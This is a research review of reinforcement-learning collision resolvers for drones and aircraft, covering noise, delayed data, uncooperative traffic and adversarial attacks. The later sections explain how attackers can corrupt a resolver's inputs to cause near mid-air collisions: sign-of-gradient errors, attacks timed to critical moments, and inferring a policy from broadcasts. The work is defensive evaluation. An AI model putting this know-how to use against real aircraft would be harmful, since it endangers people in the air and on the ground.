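A learned policy can have fewer losses than MVP under noise without being more robust to it. In an invented example, noise raises MVP's losses from 10 to 20 and a learned policy's from 4 to 14. The learned policy is safer on both exact and noisy data, but noise adds 10 losses to each method. A test of robustness should compare how much each method's losses rise from exact to noisy data, not just the final counts.

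The gap between the two policies may also be small because the policy trained with noise is a weak baseline, since noise can make learning harder.

Noise levels are also hard to interpret without the separation minimum. The 500-metre offsets in the airliner study by Badea and colleagues are about 5% of the 5 NM minimum, while 30 metres is 60% of a 50-metre minimum. A policy that copes well with noise at 5% of the minimum may do badly at 60%.

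Fremond, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Resilient multi-agent reinforcement learning for centralised tactical conflict resolution under uncertain perturbations*, found a much larger benefit from training with bad data. They exposed a ground-based resolver to positioning noise, communication loss and sensor defects, and the most resilient version had a third as many critical safety violations as the version trained in ideal conditions.

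The two results are compatible if resolvers cope easily with random noise but not with lost messages. But the threefold reduction came from training on several disturbances together and was measured in tests with aircraft that did not cooperate, so it doesn't show which disturbance mattered. Even so, the reduction means the Dutch result doesn't prove that training on clean data is enough.

Errors that someone chooses in order to cause a collision are also a different problem, because they do not average out.

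### Merging drones at a vertiport

*Centralized Landing Flow Merging for Drones Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Vlaskin, Groot and colleagues, 2026) studies a setting where surveillance errors could matter a great deal. Ten drones converge on a vertiport, a landing site for drones or air taxis. They start 5 to 20 NM from the point where they must line up for landing, in any direction within 45° of the approach line. A single network on the ground gives them all speed and heading commands.

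Vlaskin and colleagues chose central control partly because sensor errors and unknown intentions could make it hard for drones to separate themselves in such a small area. However, the network received complete state information for every drone in the simulation, so the experiment did not test sensor error.

It includes a crude form of delay. The network gives commands every 50 seconds and MVP every 10, to reflect the time a ground system needs to collect data, calculate and send instructions. The longer interval also made training faster. At 15 m/s a drone flies 750 metres between commands, more than five times the 139-metre separation minimum used in testing. But the network still decides on current data, so this is closer to Pham and colleagues' committed manoeuvres than to stale surveillance.

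Over 10,000 episodes, the network and MVP both averaged practically no losses of separation, but the network had 0.015% more outliers and finished the merge 25% sooner. Vlaskin and colleagues conclude that MVP was marginally safer, but if the 0.015% refers to episodes, the difference is one or two episodes, too few to rank the methods. They suspect that the 50-second interval caused some of the outliers, but a reward that mixes safety with efficiency could also have done so. Running MVP every 50 seconds as well would show how much the interval matters.

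The training method may help more with surveillance errors than the delay model does. Vlaskin and colleagues trained the network with a separation minimum of 278 metres and tested it at 139, which closed most of the gap to MVP. A policy that has learned to keep 278 metres away has a 139-metre buffer, more than the combined error of two receivers that are each 60 metres off. The buffer takes up space, which is scarce near a landing site.

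Missing data would be harder to handle. The network only accepts inputs for exactly ten drones, so if one drone's messages stop, the system has to fill in invented values, which the network would treat as real. As next steps, Vlaskin and colleagues recommend using an attention network and training with sensor noise. They also write that learning-based methods seem to be safer than geometric ones under sensor uncertainty, but they cite their own 2025 study for this, so it is not independent confirmation.

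### What has been tested and what has not

Noise is the best-studied of the three problems. Experiments that isolate late or missing data appear to be rare.

| Study | Resolver | Position noise | Late or missing data | Clean-trained policy tested on bad data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badea and colleagues | Learned, airliners | Up to 500 metres | Instructions carried out up to 3 seconds late | No |
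| Rahman and colleagues, 2024 | Geometric, drones | 30-metre accuracy | None | Does not apply |
| Vlaskin and colleagues, 2025 | Learned, drones | Gaussian | None | Yes |
| Vlaskin and colleagues, 2026 | Learned, landing drones | None | One command every 50 seconds | No |
| Fremond and colleagues, 2026 | Learned, drones and air taxis | Yes | Communication loss | Yes |

The airliner study delays aircraft's responses to instructions rather than the surveillance data. An aircraft that responds three seconds late still received an instruction based on current data, and the next observation shows where it went. When surveillance is late, every observation is out of date, including those needed to detect a mistake.

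Several teams deliberately leave out late or missing data. Zongo and colleagues say their work does not cover communication delay, lost messages or Remote ID updates that arrive at different times. Rahman and colleagues built an ADS-L add-on for BlueSky that can simulate lost messages, but turned that feature off to study position errors alone.

The largest gaps are in tests that combine faults. A one-second delay and a 30-metre error might each be harmless but together use up the policy's safety margin, much as dense traffic and errors compounded each other in Pham and colleagues' tests. Learned policies also need tests with errors that stay in the same direction for many seconds, with traffic denser than in training, and with several tracks missing at once. Radar data is another gap, because most of this work concerns drones. A resolver for airliners would receive a mixture of radar positions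 and ADS-B reports of different ages.

An experiment could reuse the Dutch design, training one policy on perfect data and another on data with delays and losses, then testing both on the same traffic at several levels of delay and loss. Researchers could replay recorded gaps in reception instead of dropping messages at random. A third policy that also receives the age of each track would show whether the main obstacle is the missing data or the network's inability to detect that data is missing.

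Reception can also fail in only one direction, so that drone A receives B's messages but B receives none of A's. Rahman and colleagues warn that outdated information makes conflict detection asymmetric in this way. Policies trained only against copies of themselves, all with working reception, learn to rely on the other drone to do its share of the avoiding. When B receives nothing from A, B flies straight on and A has to resolve the conflict alone.

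## Experiments with aircraft that do not cooperate

An aircraft with perfect reception can also leave its neighbour to do all the avoiding if it has no resolver, ignores its resolver's instructions or uses a different resolver from its neighbour's. Many learned resolvers were trained without any such aircraft.

### What a network learns from copies of itself

Most of the resolvers in the previous sections trained by self-play, in which a network trains against copies of itself. So did the one in *General real-time three-dimensional multi-aircraft conflict resolution method using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, which puts the same network on every aircraft. Brittain and colleagues also made every aircraft an Airbus A320, so all of them had the same range of speeds. Ground-based resolvers, such as the one by Fremond and colleagues, send instructions to all the traffic and assume that every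 aircraft obeys. *Noncooperative Coordination* (2026) notes that much of the work on conflict resolution assumes either cooperation or central enforcement.

Suppose two drones fly at 20 m/s towards a right-angle crossing, each 1,000 metres away, and must stay 100 metres apart. If their speeds become u and w, they pass each other at a distance of

1,000 · |u − w| / √(u² + w²)

| What the drones do | Closest approach |
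|---|---|
| Neither changes speed | 0 metres |
| One speeds up by 2.57 m/s, the other slows down by 2.57 m/s | 180 metres |
| Only one changes speed, by slowing down | 97 metres |
| Only one changes speed, by speeding up | 85 metres |
| Both slow down by 2.57 m/s | 0 metres |

A change of 2.57 m/s is 5 knots, or one speed step in Aziz and Wei's study. Zongo and Wei also limit their drones to slowing down, holding speed or speeding up, and they use a 100-metre minimum.

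In self-play, one speed change by each drone keeps the pair far enough apart, and the reward discourages a second by penalizing speed changes. When the other drone does nothing, the same change leaves the pair 3 metres short of the required separation. A second 5-knot reduction at any time in the next 45 seconds would restore it. But in training, the other drone had always sped up by then, so the network has little or no experience of an intruder still flying at 20 m/s.

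Cooperation also reduces the warning time that drones need. With 5-knot speed changes, a cooperating pair reaches 100 metres of separation if it acts 28 seconds before the crossing, while a drone that slows down alone needs 52 seconds.

*Multi-UAV Conflict Resolution with Graph Convolutional Reinforcement Learning* (2021) includes a small, unintended test with an uncooperative aircraft. Three drones trained together for 10,000 episodes before an untrained fourth joined. The group's total reward was lower at first, while the newcomer tried actions at random. Conflicts among four drones are also harder than among three, so the newcomer's behaviour may explain only part of the drop.

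### Four kinds of uncooperative aircraft

Aircraft can fail to cooperate in at least four ways, which pose different problems for a resolver:

- Some cannot cooperate. *Urban air traffic management for collision avoidance with non-cooperative airspace users* (2022) gives birds and privately flown drones as examples. Birds do try to get out of the way, but they are more likely to manage it when an aircraft is slow and easy to see or hear, and air taxis may fly quietly at up to 150 knots.
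- Some receive an instruction and follow it late or not at all.
- Some run a different algorithm. They do avoid others, but their manoeuvre may cancel out the resolver's.
- Some try to collide.

As is typical, Zongo and Wei's network receives each intruder's position, heading and speed, but not who or what is flying it. All four kinds of intruder therefore look like cooperative traffic until a cooperative aircraft would have reacted. A network that receives only the current observation has no record of whether an intruder has reacted so far. A recurrent network keeps a running summary of past observations, so it could in principle learn to tell the four kinds apart.

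### Traffic without a resolver

When only some aircraft have a resolver, even a perfect one can't prevent every loss of separation. If a share p of the fleet is equipped and aircraft meet at random, neither aircraft has a resolver in (1 − p)² of encounters. With half the fleet equipped, that is a quarter of encounters, and in another half only one aircraft has a resolver. With 90% equipped, the figures are 1% and 18%. A fair test has to separately count the encounters that involve at least one equipped aircraft. Otherwise a falling score may only reflect encounters that no resolver could influence.

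*Improving Autonomous Separation Assurance through Distributed Reinforcement Learning with Attention Networks* separately varies the share of aircraft with separation logic and the share with working communication in a fleet of 100. Aircraft without separation logic keep to their planned altitude and speed, while those without communication receive no information about other traffic for the whole flight. This is a better design than a single "non-cooperative" setting because an aircraft that cannot detect others may still be running a resolver.

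Some of the networks in earlier sections trained in traffic that never gave way. In Groot and colleagues' 2024 drone study, 19 of every 20 drones held their course, and in the airliner study that used a diffusion policy, every intruder did. Both networks performed well, so reinforcement learning can produce a policy that avoids conflicts without help from the other aircraft, at least when those aircraft fly straight.

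A policy trained only against passive traffic may have the opposite weakness. Slowing down always works against such traffic, so training doesn't teach the network when to speed up. If two copies meet at the crossing, both slow down and still arrive together. Training against passive traffic therefore can't replace self-play, and a network for mixed traffic probably needs both.

### Late and refused instructions

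With 50 seconds to go, a late response reduces the separation only slightly. The 180-metre separation shrinks by 1.6 metres for each second of delay if the drone that should speed up responds late, and by 2 metres if the drone that should slow down does. A refusal reduces it by at least 83 metres. Delay becomes dangerous when the resolver detects the conflict late, because the drones may then need all the remaining time.

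The airliners in Badea and colleagues' study responded at most 3 seconds late, but real delays can be longer. *Validation of e-Conspicuity and Conflict Detection and Resolution Services in GA-UAS Encounter* describes flight tests in which a system sent conflict advisories during encounters between a crewed light aircraft and a drone. Navigation errors and communication delays of more than five seconds affected the system's performance. The tests used real aircraft, but they do not show how a learned policy would handle a pilot who refuses an instruction.

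A policy also needs training with aircraft that refuse advisories, not only with aircraft that respond late. When an aircraft responds late, the resolver's original plan still roughly works and it is usually best to continue, but when an aircraft refuses, the best response is for another aircraft to make a larger manoeuvre. The two cases look identical for the first few seconds, and waiting to tell them apart uses up the time needed for the larger manoeuvre. Operational records are needed to establish how often pilots and controllers depart from advisories in practice.

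### Two operators, two algorithms

Several companies may fly drones over the same city, and each will probably keep its software private. *Evaluating Interoperability of Deconfliction Algorithms in UAS Traffic Management* (Bilgin, Verdoucq and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when drones running two different algorithms share airspace. Neither algorithm uses learning. Optimal Reciprocal Collision Avoidance (ORCA) finds the smallest change in relative velocity that prevents a conflict, and each drone makes half of it. Potential Guidance Flow (PGFlow) treats traffic like a fluid flowing around obstacles and always steers drones to the right.

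Groups of 4, 8 or 16 drones crossed a small circle 1,000 times for each method. In the mixed runs, half the drones used one algorithm and half used the other. The table gives the risk ratio, which is the number of NMACs (here approaches within 15 metres) divided by the number that occurred without any avoidance.

| Drones | All ORCA | All PGFlow | Half and half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
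| 8 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| 16 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.16 |

Bilgin and colleagues describe the mixture's performance as comparable to that of either algorithm alone. However, the mixture was worse than either one at every density, with a risk ratio 45% to 75% above their average. It was still much safer than no avoidance.

Bilgin and colleagues suspect that drones that don't share their intentions fail to coordinate. The steering rules suggest how this could happen when two drones meet nearly head-on, one flying north and the other south. PGFlow turns the northbound drone right, to the east. If the smallest change for the southbound ORCA drone is a left turn, it also moves east, and the conflict remains. Two PGFlow drones would both turn right and pass safely.

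ORCA explicitly assigns each drone half of the correction, the same sharing that self-play teaches implicitly. If the other drone does nothing, ORCA recalculates at each step and makes half of the remaining correction, so it makes most of the correction within a few steps if there is enough time. A learned policy may or may not do this. MVP gives each aircraft the whole correction, so it should work in a simple encounter with accurate data even if the intruder does nothing.

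Bilgin and colleagues' simulator can also include a drone that ignores the others or one steered by a person, but they left both out of these runs so that every method was tested in the same traffic.

### Learned policies with an unfamiliar partner

In *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Sharifi, Kim and colleagues put separately trained policies in the same airspace. Two companies each fly ten delivery drones over a suburb of Dallas, on four routes that merge in pairs and then cross. The drones change only their speed, and an NMAC is an approach within 100 metres. Each company uses either a policy learned only from its own drones' experience or a rule-based one. The table shows the average NMACs per episode, first when company B's drones are slower and have a shorter sensing range, then when both companies' drones are identical.

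| Company A | Company B | NMACs, B's drones weaker | NMACs, identical drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | Rule-based | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Learned | Learned | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Learned | Rule-based | 0.006 | 0.14 |

(The figures for identical drones don't quite fit together. The simulation removes both aircraft after an NMAC, so an average of 0.30 should leave 19.4 successful flights out of 20, but the reported average is 19.79.)

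The safest pairing was a learned policy with a rule-based one. The learned policy had trained alongside the rule-based one for 2,500 episodes, so its partner was familiar, and the result does not necessarily contradict the idea that learned policies depend on copies of themselves. The partner's rules also never changed. When both policies learn, each one's surroundings keep changing as the other learns, which Razzaghi and colleagues list as a known difficulty of training agents independently.

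What the learned policies observe may also matter. Each one receives data only on aircraft that will reach the next merge or crossing before it does. This builds in a right-of-way rule under which the later aircraft does the avoiding, and the earlier one has no information about it. The rule-based policy also accounts for the nearest aircraft behind, so it can cover a gap that two learned policies share. The learned policies' limited observation would be a serious weakness if a drone without a resolver were due to arrive second, because the learned drone ahead could not react to it.

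Sharifi and colleagues report that, with two learned fleets, about 75% of the remaining near mid-air collisions (NMACs) involved one drone from each company. This isn't good evidence that drones from different companies coordinate badly, because the routes that merge always belong to different companies. Drones from the same company meet only when following one another along a route or at the final crossing.

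In the same experiments, when both fleets flew identical drones, the rule-based fleet finished its flights in 5.02 minutes on average, while the learned fleet sharing its airspace took 5.46 minutes. The learned fleet may have adapted partly by giving way more often. If so, an operator whose software never yields could gain time at the expense of competitors whose software learns.

None of these tests pairs a policy with a partner it did not train with. The policies needed for such a test may already exist, since Sharifi and colleagues trained every combination from five random starts. Pairing company A's policy from one run with company B's from another would give 20 unfamiliar pairs for each combination with two learned policies. If those pairs did as well as the original five, the policies would have learned to handle other traffic in general. If they did much worse, each original pair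 would have learned a convention that its two policies share only with each other, such as which company goes first at a merge.

### Uncooperative drones and crewed aircraft

The 2026 study by Fremond and colleagues comes closest to directly testing a learned resolver among uncooperative traffic. Its ground-based resolver uses a transformer with one shared policy. In the uncooperative scenarios, the resolver can instruct only some of the aircraft. The others, which may be drones, air taxis, commercial airliners or light aircraft, fly without regard to it.

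The threefold reduction in critical safety violations from training on several disturbances, such as lost messages, came in this uncooperative traffic. The other results depended on who was flying:

- The most resilient version remained robust when cooperative and uncooperative aircraft flew together and the uncooperative ones had fixed intentions.
- It had a modest weakness when all the traffic was uncooperative and the intruders' intentions changed during the flight.
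- With crewed aircraft in the same airspace, operations remained hazardous, because the resolver's look-ahead was short and left too little time to react.

These findings therefore cover only two broad conditions, in which some or all of the aircraft are uncooperative, and do not show how many uncooperative aircraft the resolver can tolerate between them. The cause of the weak result is also unclear, because that condition combines more uncooperative aircraft with changing intentions. The changing intentions may be the larger problem, since an intruder that holds its course is easy to predict from its present motion.

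It is also unclear whether the resolver needed to train with intruders. The comparison varies how much bad data each version trained on, and that alone was enough for a threefold reduction. A plausible reason is that communication loss imitates non-cooperation. If lost messages include instructions, an aircraft that receives none flies on as if it had refused, and the network practices working around it. If so, a resolver could learn to handle passive intruders without any in its training traffic. But training with them might still bring a further gain, and lost messages are poor practice for aircraft that turn unexpectedly.

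Crewed aircraft are a hazard partly because of their speed. A drone flying at 20 m/s needs 50 seconds to move 1 km away from a light aircraft's path, and a light aircraft flying at 60 m/s covers 3 km in that time. The drone has to do all the avoiding because the other aircraft does not cooperate. A longer look-ahead or separate airspace would remove this limit, but more training would not.

Separating the effect of unfamiliar refusals from that of changing intentions would take two policies, one trained with full cooperation and the other with, say, 20% of aircraft refusing every instruction. Testing both with 0%, 5%, 20% and 50% of aircraft refusing would show how much of any drop in performance comes from unfamiliarity. Repeating the tests with the refusing aircraft also turning at random would show how much comes from changing intentions.

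### Opponents that try to collide

A hostile aircraft is harder to avoid than a passive one because it responds to the resolver's manoeuvre. In the crossing example, an equally fast attacker can keep the predicted miss distance at zero by copying the other drone's speed changes, so a resolver that can only change speed on a fixed route has no defence. Turns and altitude changes help, but no policy can guarantee separation from an attacker with better performance, so the useful measure is how difficult the attack is.

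The idea of training such an opponent comes from outside aviation. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning Framework for Benchmarking Collision Avoidance Mechanisms in Autonomous Vehicles*, Behzadan and Munir (2018) trained a simulated racing car to hit another car. At each step, it received 200 points for a collision, minus its distance to the target. They trained it against a learned driving policy and against a conventional controller that plans ahead using a model of the car.

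| Target | Training episodes for the attacker | Time to collision |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional driver | 470 | 22 seconds |
| Learned driver | 890 | 51 seconds |

The learned driver lasted more than twice as long as the conventional one, and the attacker needed nearly twice as much training to hit it. Behzadan and Munir concluded that the learned driver was more resilient to direct collisions. But they compared only two drivers and did not measure how often either crashed without an attacker, so the result doesn't show that learned resolvers in general withstand attacks better than conventional ones. It also may not apply to aircraft, which have more room to escape than cars on a track.

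Their framework includes two other attacker goals that matter for drones. The attacker can try to make the target hit a third vehicle while avoiding a collision itself, or use the target's avoidance manoeuvres to push it onto a chosen path. They cite a 2015 conference paper by Pierpaoli, Egerstedt and Rahmani on changing a drone's flight path by threatening it with a collision. Any resolver that reliably gives way is vulnerable to this, learned or not. A policy that has learned to do all the avoiding among uncooperative traffic may be easier to steer this way than one that relies on other aircraft to help.

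Gleave and colleagues' *Adversarial Policies*, released in 2019 and published in 2020, is the best-known later work on learned opponents. Its attacker can influence the victim's inputs only by how it moves in their shared environment. *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (2023) applies this kind of attack to teams of agents trained to cooperate, as most learned resolvers are. Both papers give reason to run the same test on aircraft, but they don't show how learned resolvers would perform in it.

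For aircraft, the test could reuse an existing simulator. Researchers would freeze a trained resolver, give one intruder the same performance as the other aircraft and reward it for causing NMACs. Limiting the intruder to normal speeds and turn rates would also show which ordinary-looking behaviour the resolver handles worst, which is useful even without a real attacker. Researchers should also test the intruder against MVP and a resolver trained with uncooperative traffic. If it could cause NMACs against all three, that would suggest a limit of aircraft performance rather than a fault of the network.

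## Experiments with deliberately corrupted inputs

An attacker can cause a collision without flying an aircraft, by changing the data that a resolver receives. In the experiments below, researchers test this in a simulator by altering the numbers in the observation before the network receives them.

### What the attacker knows, can change and tries to do

The result of an attack experiment depends heavily on how much the attacker knows about the network. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's weights and can calculate how its output responds to each input. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks the weights and applies errors that follow some general pattern. However, Panda and Guo (2025) argue in *Meta Policy Switching for Secure UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Airspace* that an outsider could infer the drones' policy from the positions and speeds they broadcast, so keeping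 the weights secret may not be enough to protect it.

The experiment must also limit the errors, because an attacker who can change the inputs without limit can always defeat the resolver. Usually each input has its own limit κᵢ, so an input with true value sᵢ can be given any false value between sᵢ − κᵢ and sᵢ + κᵢ. Zongo and colleagues chose limits to match receiver errors in city streets: 60 metres for each horizontal coordinate, 2 m/s for speed and 5° for heading.

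These limits allow large position errors. If the attacker shifts two drones in opposite directions, their relative position can be wrong by 120 metres along each axis, or 170 metres diagonally. Two drones 30 metres apart could then appear to be 200 metres apart, twice the study's 100-metre minimum separation.

Finally, the attacker needs a goal that a computer can calculate. "Cause a collision" is hard to optimise because a collision may be many decisions away, so researchers use substitutes, such as making the traffic look as dangerous as possible, making it look safe, or making the network abandon the action it prefers. These goals lead to different errors, and a policy that withstands attacks with one goal may not withstand attacks with another.

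### Why aligned errors do more harm than random ones

Zongo and colleagues' attack uses V, the network's estimate of the total reward still to come. V is low when the network estimates that a breach of separation is likely. Let gᵢ be the slope of V with respect to input i, meaning how much V changes when that input rises by one unit. If the attacker adds an error δᵢ to each input, V changes by about

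g₁·δ₁ + g₂·δ₂ + … + gₙ·δₙ

The attacker can minimise this sum one input at a time. Where the slope is positive, they lower the input as far as the limit allows, and where it is negative, they raise it:

δᵢ = −κᵢ · sign(gᵢ)

V then falls by κ₁·|g₁| + κ₂·|g₂| + … + κₙ·|gₙ|. One calculation of the slopes gives all the errors, so the attack needs very little computing.

In Zongo and colleagues' study, the observation contains 36 numbers, six for the ownship and six for each of up to five intruders. The six are two position coordinates, heading, speed, distance to the destination and the previous action. Suppose that all 36 numbers have equal weight, so that an error at the limit shifts V by one unit up or down. The attacker's errors all shift V in the same direction, for a total of 36 units. Random errors of the same size mostly cancel out, and their total has a standard deviation of √36 = 6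 units. The chance that random errors would all shift V in the attacker's direction is 1 in 2³⁶, or about 1 in 69 billion.

The attacker's advantage over random noise is the square root of the number of inputs, so it grows with longer observations. It is smaller if a few inputs have most of the weight. If one input had all of it, random noise would push that input the wrong way half the time, so the attacker would gain little by choosing the direction. Zongo and colleagues list limits only for position, heading and speed. If they left the other two kinds of input unchanged, 24 numbers remain, and the totals are 24 units for the attack and about 5 for noise.

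The formula is exact only if V is linear over the whole range of errors. Over 60 metres V may curve, in which case a more harmful set of errors may exist. An attacker can get closer to that set by taking many small steps and recalculating the slopes after each one, a method called projected gradient descent. Panda and Guo used 50 steps.

Tests with random noise, such as the 2025 study by Vlaskin and colleagues, therefore can't stand in for tests with an attacker.

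### Attacking at a few chosen moments

An attacker can also choose when to act. Wang, Yang and colleagues tested this in *Explainable and Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Mobility* (2022), using a small system that is now mainly of historical interest. They describe their work as the first on how learned air traffic controllers respond to such attacks.

Wang and colleagues' system steers one aircraft through flat airspace towards a target, among 3 to 25 other aircraft that fly fixed routes and never react. It estimates the future reward of nine actions, each a combination of a speed change and a turn. One network estimates the reward for reaching the target and another the reward for safety, and the system rules out any action with a below-average safety estimate. In 500 scenarios with ten routes, the aircraft collided in 2.0% of cases with the full system, compared with 11.8%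 to 15.0% with three simpler versions.

The attack uses the same sign rule, but to make the network's highest-rated action less likely rather than to lower V. Wang and colleagues limited the error on each of the 20 inputs to 0.03 but did not explain what that means in metres. The attacker turns the nine estimates into probabilities and acts only when the gap between the highest and the lowest exceeds a threshold. In an empty sky, the nine actions are about equally good, so the gap is small and a wrong choice does little harm. Just before a crossing, the network may rate one action much higher than the others, which makes the gap large.

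Attacking about 25% of time steps chosen this way caused as many collisions as attacking every step. Attacking 10% was enough to match the effect of a constant attack on conflicts, flight time and failures to arrive. When the attacker chose steps at random, flight times rose noticeably only after more than half of the steps contained errors.

Attacks on the target-seeking network also caused more collisions. Wang and colleagues explain that the aircraft took longer to arrive and so spent more time among other traffic. The safety network received the same false observation, which may have added to the effect.

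The timed attack changed the results of the best-performing version much more than those of the simpler ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that a more capable model is more vulnerable, because an attacker can use its accurate estimates to tell when an action matters. But the simpler versions already collided in more than one case in ten without any attack, and the comparison measures only how much each version changed, so it doesn't show that the better version ended up less safe. Wang and colleagues recommend keeping the design of such controllers secret, which helps only if attackers cannot infer the policy in other ways.

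### Training a policy against the attack

Zongo and colleagues used the sign formula both to attack a resolver and to train one that withstands the attack. In their BlueSky simulation, two routes of about 10 km cross and later merge. Drones enter each route at least 30 seconds apart, cruise at 20 m/s and adjust their speed once a second. Each drone receives data on intruders within 500 metres.

At each step, a drone receives the false observation with the lowest V with probability R, and accurate data otherwise. Zongo and colleagues assume that the attacker can alter the whole observation at once, because the positions of the ownship and its neighbours all come from satellite navigation. But the simulated attacker calculates errors separately for each drone's observation, so the same intruder can appear north of its true position to one drone and south of it to another. In this respect the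 attack is stronger than spoofing the intruder's own receiver, which would give every drone the same wrong position for it.

Zongo and colleagues first trained a nominal policy on accurate data and froze it. They then trained a second network on corrupted data, with R ranging from 0 to 50%. They always computed the errors from the frozen network's slopes, so the attack stayed the same while the second network learned. The reward always used the aircraft's true positions, because those determine whether they collide.

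They added two penalties to the usual training objective:

- An invariance penalty grows when the network gives different probabilities for the three speed commands on accurate and corrupted versions of the same situation. If it would slow down with 80% probability on accurate data and 30% on corrupted data, the penalty pushes the two figures together.
- An anchoring penalty grows when the network departs from the nominal policy on accurate data.

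Each penalty has a weakness when used alone. A network can satisfy the invariance penalty by giving the same answer to every input. When Zongo and colleagues removed the anchoring penalty, the policy had many NMACs even on accurate data. With only the anchoring penalty, the policy did well at low corruption but got sharply worse once more than about half of the observations were false. The version with both penalties did best.

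### How far the robust policy held

Zongo and colleagues tested both policies over 100 episodes at each corruption rate. An NMAC here is an approach within 100 metres.

| Share of observations corrupted | NMACs per episode, nominal policy | NMACs per episode, robust policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Near zero | Near zero |
| About 25% | Near zero | Near zero |
| About 35% | Rising steeply | Near zero |
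| 95% | About 18 | About 5 |

The nominal policy's tolerance of 25% is perhaps the most surprising result, since its training included no corrupted observations. This is probably because a drone makes a decision every second, and after a wrong speed change, the next accurate observation usually lets it change back.

Based on the robust policy's score, roughly 13 of the nominal policy's 18 NMACs at 95% corruption came from unfamiliarity with corrupted inputs and 5 from the difficulty of working with them. The robust policy was trained on at most 50% corruption, so a network trained at 95% might have done better.

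Robust training modestly extended the range of near-zero NMACs, from about 25% corruption to about 35%. Its larger benefit came at high corruption, but neither policy was safe there. Even five NMACs per episode would be unacceptable in service.

Zongo and colleagues regard the lack of persistent attacks as the main limit of their study. Their model corrupts each one-second step independently of the last, so at corruption probability R, runs of false observations last 1/(1 − R) steps on average. That is 1.3 seconds at 25% corruption and 1.5 seconds at 35%. Real attacks on satellite navigation typically persist and move the reported position smoothly in one direction, so the false track looks like plausible flight. A drone may then receive no accurate observation in time to correct itself. Zongo and colleagues expect the robust policy's advantage to shrink as attacks become more persistent.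 At 95% corruption, runs last 20 seconds on average, which is closer to a persistent attack, but the errors can still change direction from one second to the next.

The independent errors could also be easy to detect because they are implausible. A reported position that jumps 60 metres in a second does not match the reported speed of a drone flying at 20 metres per second. The experiment includes no check that would reject such reports, so it may overstate the harm from brief errors and understate the harm from slow, consistent ones.

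Another gap is that the simulated attacker corrupts steps at random, while the attack by Wang and colleagues concentrated on the important ones. A drone takes about 500 seconds to fly one of Zongo and colleagues' routes, so an attacker who could corrupt 35% of the flight would have 175 seconds. An intruder on a right-angle collision course is within sensing range for about 18 seconds before the two would meet, so the attacker could cover nine such encounters from beginning to end. Near-zero NMACs at 35% random corruption therefore do not show that the drones would be safe from an attacker who corrupted the same share of steps but chose which ones.

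Zongo and colleagues also point out that they compared their policy only with the nominal one. The results show that training with adversarial errors helps, but they do not show that their formula works better than slower attack methods or adding random noise during training. The published spread measures variation across test episodes, not across repeated training runs.

It is also unclear which network's gradients the attacker used in the tests. If they came from the frozen nominal policy, as in training, the errors targeted that policy's weak points, and the robust policy was not tested against an attack designed for it. A fair test would recalculate the errors from the robust network's gradients.

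### Correcting the data or overriding the decision

In July 2026, Zongo and Wei asked whether a safety layer could protect a nominal policy without changing the network, as robust training does. They used the same kind of traffic, with about 65 drones per episode, but a different attack, which hides danger by making drones appear further apart than they are and approaching drones appear to move apart. The errors are present at every step, and R now sets their size. At R = 50%, every position is wrong by up to 30 metres per coordinate, half of the 60-metre limit.

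Both versions of the safety layer first work out the most dangerous situation that could be true given the data received. The designer chooses a value, Rmax, for the largest error to guard against. With Rmax = 0.7, each drone may be up to 42 metres from its reported position, so the layer treats each pair as 84 metres closer together than reported. It also adjusts their speeds by up to 1.4 m/s so that they appear to close faster.

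Observation filtering gives this pessimistic picture to the policy, which then decides as usual. Action filtering leaves the policy's input alone and checks its decision against a safety condition. For a pair of drones at distance d, in metres, the condition uses a safety margin

h = d² − 100² + α · d · (rate at which d is growing)

where α, in seconds, sets how much the closing speed counts. The chosen action must leave h at no less than 80% of its present value one second later. If the policy's action fails this check, the layer substitutes the nearest action that passes.

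Only observation filtering worked. The table gives NMACs per episode, over 100 episodes at each level, with Rmax = 0.7.

| Size of the error (R) | No filter | Observation filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (accurate data) | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 25% | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 35% | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 75% | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 100% | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| Average over all levels tested | 0.24 | 0.02 |

With corrupted data, observation filtering cut the average number of near mid-air collisions (NMACs) by about 90% and raised the average minimum separation from 250 to 375 metres. With accurate data, however, NMACs rose from 0.02 to 0.08 per episode (2 and 8 events). If the true rates were equal, a split at least this uneven would occur about 11% of the time, so the increase may be chance, although it is plausible that the policy was reacting to dangers that did not exist.

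If the increase is real, the filter should probably not run all the time. It prevents roughly 0.23 NMACs per episode under attack and adds 0.06 when the data are accurate, so running it permanently would reduce NMACs overall only if more than about a fifth of episodes were under attack. The average in the table weights every error level from 0 to 100% equally, but in service accurate data would presumably be far more common than severe corruption.

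The test also favoured the filter, because the filter does almost exactly the reverse of the attack. At R = 70%, the attacker moves two drones 42 metres further apart from each side and the filter moves them 42 metres back, so the policy receives nearly correct positions. The filter did worst at R = 0, where it corrected for errors that did not exist, and at R = 100%, where the errors were larger than its correction. When Zongo and Wei set Rmax to 0.1, the filter corrected too little, and NMACs stayed high from R = 25% upwards. When they set it to 1.0, NMACs on accurate data were again higher than without a filter. The designer therefore needs a good estimate of the errors in service. Zongo and Wei suggest an Rmax of 0.7 to 1.0 between tall buildings and 0.4 to 0.5 in suburbs.

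### Why overriding the policy failed

Action filtering barely changed the NMAC rate, even though it used the same pessimistic estimate of the situation. With Rmax at 0.7 or below, the filter seldom changed the policy's decision. With Rmax at 1.0 and little actual error, it changed nearly every decision without improving safety. An action that met the filter's condition was almost always available, so a lack of safe options was not the cause.

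Zongo and Wei blame mismatched time horizons. The safety condition covers only the next second, while the policy has learned sequences of speed changes that resolve an encounter over many seconds. An override partway through a sequence can make it fail.

The effect of α fits this explanation. If two drones flying at 20 m/s are on a right-angle collision course and the data are accurate, the condition with α = 1 second allows both to hold speed until they are about 320 metres apart. With α = 5, the layer intervenes at 390 metres. With α = 20, the threshold is 750 metres, which is beyond the 500-metre sensing range, so the layer intervenes as soon as the intruder comes into range, before the policy can act. In the tests, action filtering got worse as α rose, and at 20 seconds it was less safe than no filter. Observation filtering worked about equally well at every value.

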